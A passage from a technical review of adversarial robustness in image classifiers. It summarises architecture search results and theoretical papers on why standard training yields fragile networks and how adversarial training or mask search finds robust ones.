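| Ordinary accuracy | 84.89% | 84.08% |
| AutoAttack, ℓ∞ distance 8/255 | 47.13% | 40.40% |

The evolved architecture appears to withstand nearly half of single-step attacks, but under 20 steps of PGD it correctly classifies only about 12 of the 10,000 test images. Valentim and colleagues say it would be misleading to call it robust. Its accuracy under PGD has a standard deviation of 0.07 percentage points across ten seeds, so a seed that reached even 10% would be very surprising.

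The search might have missed a better design because of its limits. Each candidate trained for at most 30 minutes. FGSM was the only practical attack for comparing candidates, since Valentim and colleagues expected a stronger one to reduce nearly all of them to zero accuracy, leaving no basis for selection. The score also gives ordinary accuracy much more weight. The winner scored 0.798, with 87.49% ordinary accuracy and 33.25% under FGSM during the search. A network with 80% ordinary accuracy and 60% under FGSM would score only 0.785.

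Adversarial training makes far more difference than the choice of architecture. Wu and colleagues applied it to the same 6,466 architectures, with three seeds each, on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets. This took about 107,000 GPU hours. The architecture with the best average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 reached 48.2% under PGD at 8/255 and had an ordinary accuracy of 79.4%.

Robustness after standard training is also a poor guide to which architectures benefit from adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 after standard training has a rank correlation of only 0.382 with the same measure after adversarial training. Ordinary accuracy after standard training has a rank correlation of 0.970 with accuracy under PGD after adversarial training. Consistent with this, NERO-Net does better than NSGA-Net under attack after standard training, but worse at 8/255 after adversarial training. Valentim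 and colleagues suspect that their network, which has eight times as many parameters as NSGA-Net, needed a different training schedule.

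## Robust networks near the starting weights

Adversarial training shows that gradient descent can get from random weights to a fairly robust network. Standard training might miss such networks because they are too far from the starting weights, because they are very rare, or because minimizing the ordinary loss leads to other networks. The evidence mainly supports the last explanation.

### A robust solution close to almost every start

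Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* that a wide enough network nearly always has a robust solution close to its starting weights. Their network has one hidden layer of m neurons with a smooth activation, and training changes only the hidden weights. They assume that the inputs have norm 1 and that the regions an adversary can reach from two examples with different labels do not touch. The robust loss is the highest loss an adversary can cause at each training example, averaged over the examples.

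For any target robust loss κ, there is a distance R that depends on κ, the data and the perturbations, but not on the network's width m. If m is at least a constant times R⁴/κ², then with probability at least 0.99 over the starting weights, some network within distance R of the start has a robust loss of at most κ. The vector of all starting weights has a length of about √(md), where d is the input dimension, so making the network 100 times wider makes R ten times smaller relative to that length.

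The proof assumes that the neural tangent kernel can represent a function that fits every example and all its permitted perturbations. Gao and colleagues do not need this assumption for a squared ReLU, but the width required in that case grows exponentially with d.

Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on d and used an ordinary ReLU. Their proof requires any two of the n training inputs, even two with the same label, to be at least s apart, where s is more than twice the permitted ℓ2 perturbation ε. The required width is a polynomial in d and (n/κ)^(1/γ), where γ = s(s − 2ε). For random inputs of the kind they consider, s is about 1.22, so the exponent 1/γ is 0.7 for ε = 0.05 but 6.5 for ε = 0.55. The required width therefore grows rapidly as ε approaches s/2.

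Under these conditions, there is a robust solution in which each neuron's weight vector is within R/m^(2/3) of its starting value, where R is again independent of m. The probability that no such solution exists near the starting weights shrinks exponentially in m^(1/3). A neuron's starting weight vector has length about √(d/m), so it moves by at most about R/(√d · m^(1/6)) of that length. Making this bound ten times smaller takes a million times as many neurons.

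Such small movements are enough because they add up. The output weights are ±1/m^(1/3), so one neuron's movement changes the score by at most about R/m, but m neurons together can change it by R. The proof constructs the robust solution in three steps:

1. Take a polynomial q(z) that is close to 1 when z is close to 1 and close to 0 when z is clearly smaller. The function f(x) = Σ yᵢ q(xᵢ·x) is then close to the label yᵢ everywhere within ε of the training input xᵢ.
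2. Suppose that each neuron is on or off at an input according to its starting weights. The score then depends linearly on the weight changes, and small changes in a wide network can reproduce f.
3. Show that the real network stays close to this simplified one at every input at once. A bound for one fixed input would not be enough, because the adversary chooses the input.

The resulting network is close to a lookup table. At inputs far from all the training examples, f is nearly zero, so the theorem guarantees nothing about test accuracy. The construction is also extreme. With 1,000 random inputs, ε = 0.05 and κ = 0.1, the proof allows q to have degree up to about 228 and bounds its coefficients only by a number above 10⁴⁰⁰.

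### How adversarial training gets there

Both papers also prove that adversarial training reaches a low loss. The attack chooses new perturbed examples after every update, so the loss keeps changing. But near the starting weights, the network is almost linear in its weights, so the loss on any fixed set of perturbed examples is nearly convex. A result from online learning, which studies learning when an opponent can choose a new loss at every step, then applies. It implies that the loss, averaged over enough steps, is at most κ above the robust loss of the best fixed network in the neighbourhood. Some network there has a robust loss near zero, so the average must be small too.

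Zhang and colleagues need a number of steps proportional to R²/κ². Their guarantee covers only the attack used in training, so the network is certain to be robust only if that attack always finds the worst perturbation. For deeper ReLU networks, Gao and colleagues have to move the weights back whenever training takes them outside the neighbourhood of the starting weights, and they prove only that the loss comes close to the lowest value available in that neighbourhood.

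In very wide networks, almost every seed has a robust fit nearby, so distance does not prevent training from fitting the examples robustly, and trying more seeds would not help much. In smaller networks, capacity could still be an obstacle. Gao and colleagues prove that an architecture able to fit any n separated examples robustly, whatever their labels, needs a VC dimension (the largest number of points it can label in every possible way) at least proportional to nd. Ordinary fitting is possible with a VC dimension of about n log n. The nd bound allows for the hardest arrangement of examples and labels, so a particular dataset may need far less.

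### A fragile component in every neuron

In *Feature Purification*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) describe how standard training can learn almost the right features and still produce a fragile network. Each input is noise plus a combination of about k patterns from a dictionary of d orthogonal patterns. The label is the sign of a weighted sum of the patterns' coefficients. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold in absolute value.

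In a robust network for these data, each neuron responds to a single pattern. Its threshold keeps it off when that pattern is absent, so an adversary gains little by adding a tiny amount of every pattern, whereas in a linear classifier those amounts would add up.

Standard training comes close to this solution:

1. By chance, some neurons start slightly more aligned with one pattern than with any other, and training amplifies the difference. If the network has somewhat more than d neurons, every pattern gets at least one.
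2. Each neuron also picks up a little of all the other patterns. In an example with label +1 the weighted sum of the patterns is positive, and in an example with label −1 it is negative. Once the gradient takes the label into account, every example that activates the neuron pushes it towards the same weighted sum of all the patterns.

A neuron therefore ends up close to its own pattern plus about k/d times the weighted sum of the others. Allen-Zhu and Li call this second part a dense mixture. If the unspecified constants are 1, d = 1,000,000 and k = 400, an ordinary input typically changes a neuron's input through the mixture by only 0.0004. But the mixture has a length of k/√d = 0.4, so a perturbation along it changes the neuron's input by 0.4 per unit of length, a thousand times as much.

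The mixture is nearly the same in every neuron, and about 400 neurons are active at once. An adversary who changes the input along this mixture can change the score by about 160 per unit of length, compared with at most √400 = 20 if the neurons were pure. On ordinary examples, the mixtures together raise the signed score by about 400 × 0.0004 = 0.16, so adding the component that makes the network fragile slightly lowers the ordinary loss. By the same estimate, the mixtures matter only if k is above about d^(1/3), so the outcome depends on how sparse the data are.

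Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training from random starting weights reaches nearly perfect accuracy with high probability, but almost zero robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius slightly below 1/√k. This remains true with unlimited data and very long training, so the probability of reaching a network that is both accurate and robust at this radius tends to zero as d grows. The perturbation depends only on the data and works for every seed.

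Adversarial training that starts from the fragile network removes the mixtures. On nearly all inputs, the network then withstands every perturbation up to a radius at which it was fragile before, even if the attack used in training takes only one gradient step. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length, so a robust network is close to the point where standard training ends. Standard training would not stay at the robust network, because it adds dense mixtures even when it starts from pure patterns.

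The proof helps the network by setting the thresholds on a fixed schedule instead of training them, and by starting adversarial training from the fragile network instead of random weights. In experiments with a 34-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, the starting point made little difference. The table gives ordinary accuracy followed by accuracy under PGD.

| Training | ℓ∞ distance 4/255 | ℓ∞ distance 8/255 |
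|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93.9%, 0.0% | 93.9%, 0.0% |
| Adversarial, from random weights | 82.3%, 61.4% | 71.6%, 45.7% |
| Adversarial, from the standard network | 83.9%, 61.9% | 73.7%, 46.0% |

In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li froze the early layers of an adversarially trained network, replaced the later layers with random weights, and applied standard training to those later layers. Robust accuracy was still 0%. When they switched to adversarial training, robust accuracy recovered, and the neurons in the layer they examined stayed strongly correlated with their previous versions. But they stopped this phase as soon as accuracy had recovered, partly because longer training could have moved the neurons further.

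### Can a network near the start be robust on new inputs?

Allen-Zhu and Li also prove a result that seems to contradict the existence of robust networks near the starting weights. The linear approximation of the network around those weights has a robust error of at least about 50% at an ℓ∞ radius where adversarial training of the full network succeeds. This holds even on noiseless data that a linear classifier can separate, and for any choice of weights in the approximation, as long as the width is at most a fixed power of d.

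The results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Gao, Zhang and their colleagues fit a finite training set, and the required width can grow with the number of examples. Allen-Zhu and Li measure robustness on new inputs, and in a different norm from Zhang and colleagues. A very wide network can fit the training set robustly with only tiny changes to its weights, but its neurons may have to learn new directions to become robust on new inputs. The distance from the starting weights to a robust network could therefore be an obstacle for training in the lazy regime. It does not explain why Allen-Zhu and Li's standard networks are fragile, because their neurons move far from the start and end up close to a robust solution.

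### Fragile features that grow faster

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) divides each input into patches. A few patches contain a strong feature of the correct class, and many contain a weak one. An adversary can erase a weak feature but not a strong one. In this setting, standard training learns mostly the weak features, rather than slightly impure ones.

A convolutional network with one filter per class can reach almost zero loss by using only the weak features or only the strong ones. From random weights, standard training learns the weak features, because the growth of a filter's weight on a feature depends on both the feature's strength and the number of patches that contain it. Near the starting weights, the network's smoothed ReLU is proportional to the cube of its input. For each patch containing the strong feature with strength α, the gradient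 therefore increases the filter's weight A on that feature by an amount proportional to A²α³. For each patch containing the weak feature with strength β, the weight B on that feature grows by an amount proportional to B²β³.

In the simulation, one patch has α = 2 and fifteen patches have β = 1. The sums are 8 and 15, so from equal starting weights the weak feature grows almost twice as fast. Once it is large enough to classify the examples, the loss is close to zero and the strong feature stops growing.

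Random differences in the starting weights can reverse this result. Ignoring noise, the strong feature wins if its largest starting weight among the filters for a class is at least 15/8 times the weak feature's largest. For a given class, this happens in about 0.4% of random starts with the simulation's 100 filters and in about a third with a single filter, often because the weak feature starts with a negative weight and never grows. Extra width therefore makes a fragile network more likely in this model, whereas on XOR it made success more likely.

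Li and Li prove that when the difference between the sums is much larger, standard training reaches high accuracy but almost zero robust accuracy with high probability.

Adversarial training begins the same way. When the weak features have grown enough, the attack erases them from the training examples and they stop contributing to the gradient. The strong features survive the attack, so their weights keep growing and eventually dominate. In the simulation, accuracy under attack was zero until this change, which came after about 150 epochs.

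However, the final network, which uses only strong features, is not robust to every permitted perturbation, although Li and Li state that it is. An adversary can add a small amount of another class's strong feature to every patch. The filters have no thresholds, and Li and Li assume so many weak patches that these additions together outweigh the few genuine strong features. The network does withstand attacks that only weaken the correct class's features, as their training attack does. A threshold would block the small additions, as it does in Allen-Zhu and Li's network and in the MNIST networks that Mądry and colleagues inspected.

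The simulation cannot confirm full robustness either. It allows perturbations of 1.2, but inputs from the two classes are only about 2 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so no classifier can have a true robust accuracy much above 50%. These problems do not affect the result for standard training.

Li and Li also ran experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They made versions of the images that matched the internal features of either a standard or an adversarially trained network, then measured how well networks classified each version during training. Networks given standard training mostly learned the features of the standard network. This result agrees with the theory, but the test is partly circular because the comparison features came from networks trained by the same two methods.

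### Robust subnetworks without weight training

Fu, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets*, found robust networks without changing any starting weights. They keep some of the weights of a random network and set the rest to zero. A mask records which weights to keep, and the search for a good mask works as follows:

1. Give every weight an adjustable score, and keep a fixed share of the weights in each layer, those with the highest scores.
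2. Use PGD to find perturbations that raise the loss of the remaining network.
3. Adjust all the scores by gradient descent to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The choice between keeping and removing a weight has no useful slope, so the method passes the gradient through as if the choice were continuous.

The search for a mask needs adversarial inputs, as weight training does, because a robust mask and a fragile one have the same loss on unperturbed images if they give the same outputs on those images.

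The results come close to those of adversarial training. In an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10, keeping 20% of the weights gave about 48% accuracy under 20-step PGD at ℓ∞ distance 8/255, 2.08 points below adversarial training of the full network. A wider network that kept 10% of its weights reached 51.39%. The table compares networks of similar final size on the full ImageNet dataset.

| Network | Perturbation limit | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
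|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 2/255 | 56.25% | 37.09% |
| 25% of a random ResNet101 | 2/255 | 60.56% | 40.65% |
| ResNet18, adversarial training | 4/255 | 50.41% | 25.46% |
| 25% of a random ResNet101 | 4/255 | 54.84% | 26.68% |

Fu and colleagues averaged their results over three seeds. They found robust subnetworks with all four starting distributions they tried, and got the best results from one that gives the weights in a layer the same size and random signs. The search worked less well when restricted to removing whole rows or kernels of weights, and failed when restricted to removing whole channels.

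They also searched for masks inside networks that had already had standard training. The full networks had almost no robust accuracy, but removing weights alone produced some fairly robust subnetworks. Masks in untrained networks gave better results, so standard training had made the weights less suitable for robust subnetworks.

This result shows that random weights can contain robust networks, but it does not show that such networks are common. There are about 10^(2.4 million) masks that keep 20% of 11 million weights. If only one mask in 10^(1 million) were robust, about 10^(1.4 million) robust masks would exist, yet nobody would ever find one by choosing masks at random. The robust masks are found by an adversarial search, which takes the place of weight training.

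### Are robust networks rare?

One could test whether robust networks are rare among accurate ones by drawing random weights repeatedly, keeping only the accurate networks, and measuring what share of them are robust. If that share were much higher than the share among networks trained by gradient descent, rarity could not explain why trained networks are fragile. Direct sampling is infeasible for image classification, because a network that guesses among ten classes has a 10⁻²⁰ chance of labeling 20 images correctly. Bayesian inference approximates this kind of sampling, and De Palma and colleagues noted evidence that Bayesian inference produces more robust networks than gradient descent does.

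In the same example from Allen-Zhu and Li's model, with 400 active neurons, we can replace each neuron's dense mixture with an error of the same length, 0.4, in its own random direction. The network is still equally far from the pure solution, but the errors mostly don't add up. Their sum has a length of about √400 × 0.4 = 8 instead of 160, and the fastest possible change in the score rises only from 20 to about 21.5 per unit of length.

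Almost all networks at this distance from the pure solution are therefore nearly as robust as the pure network. Gradient descent reaches one of the rare fragile ones because the ordinary loss pushes all the neurons in the same direction. This comparison covers only a small region of weight space, and accurate networks elsewhere could be mostly fragile.
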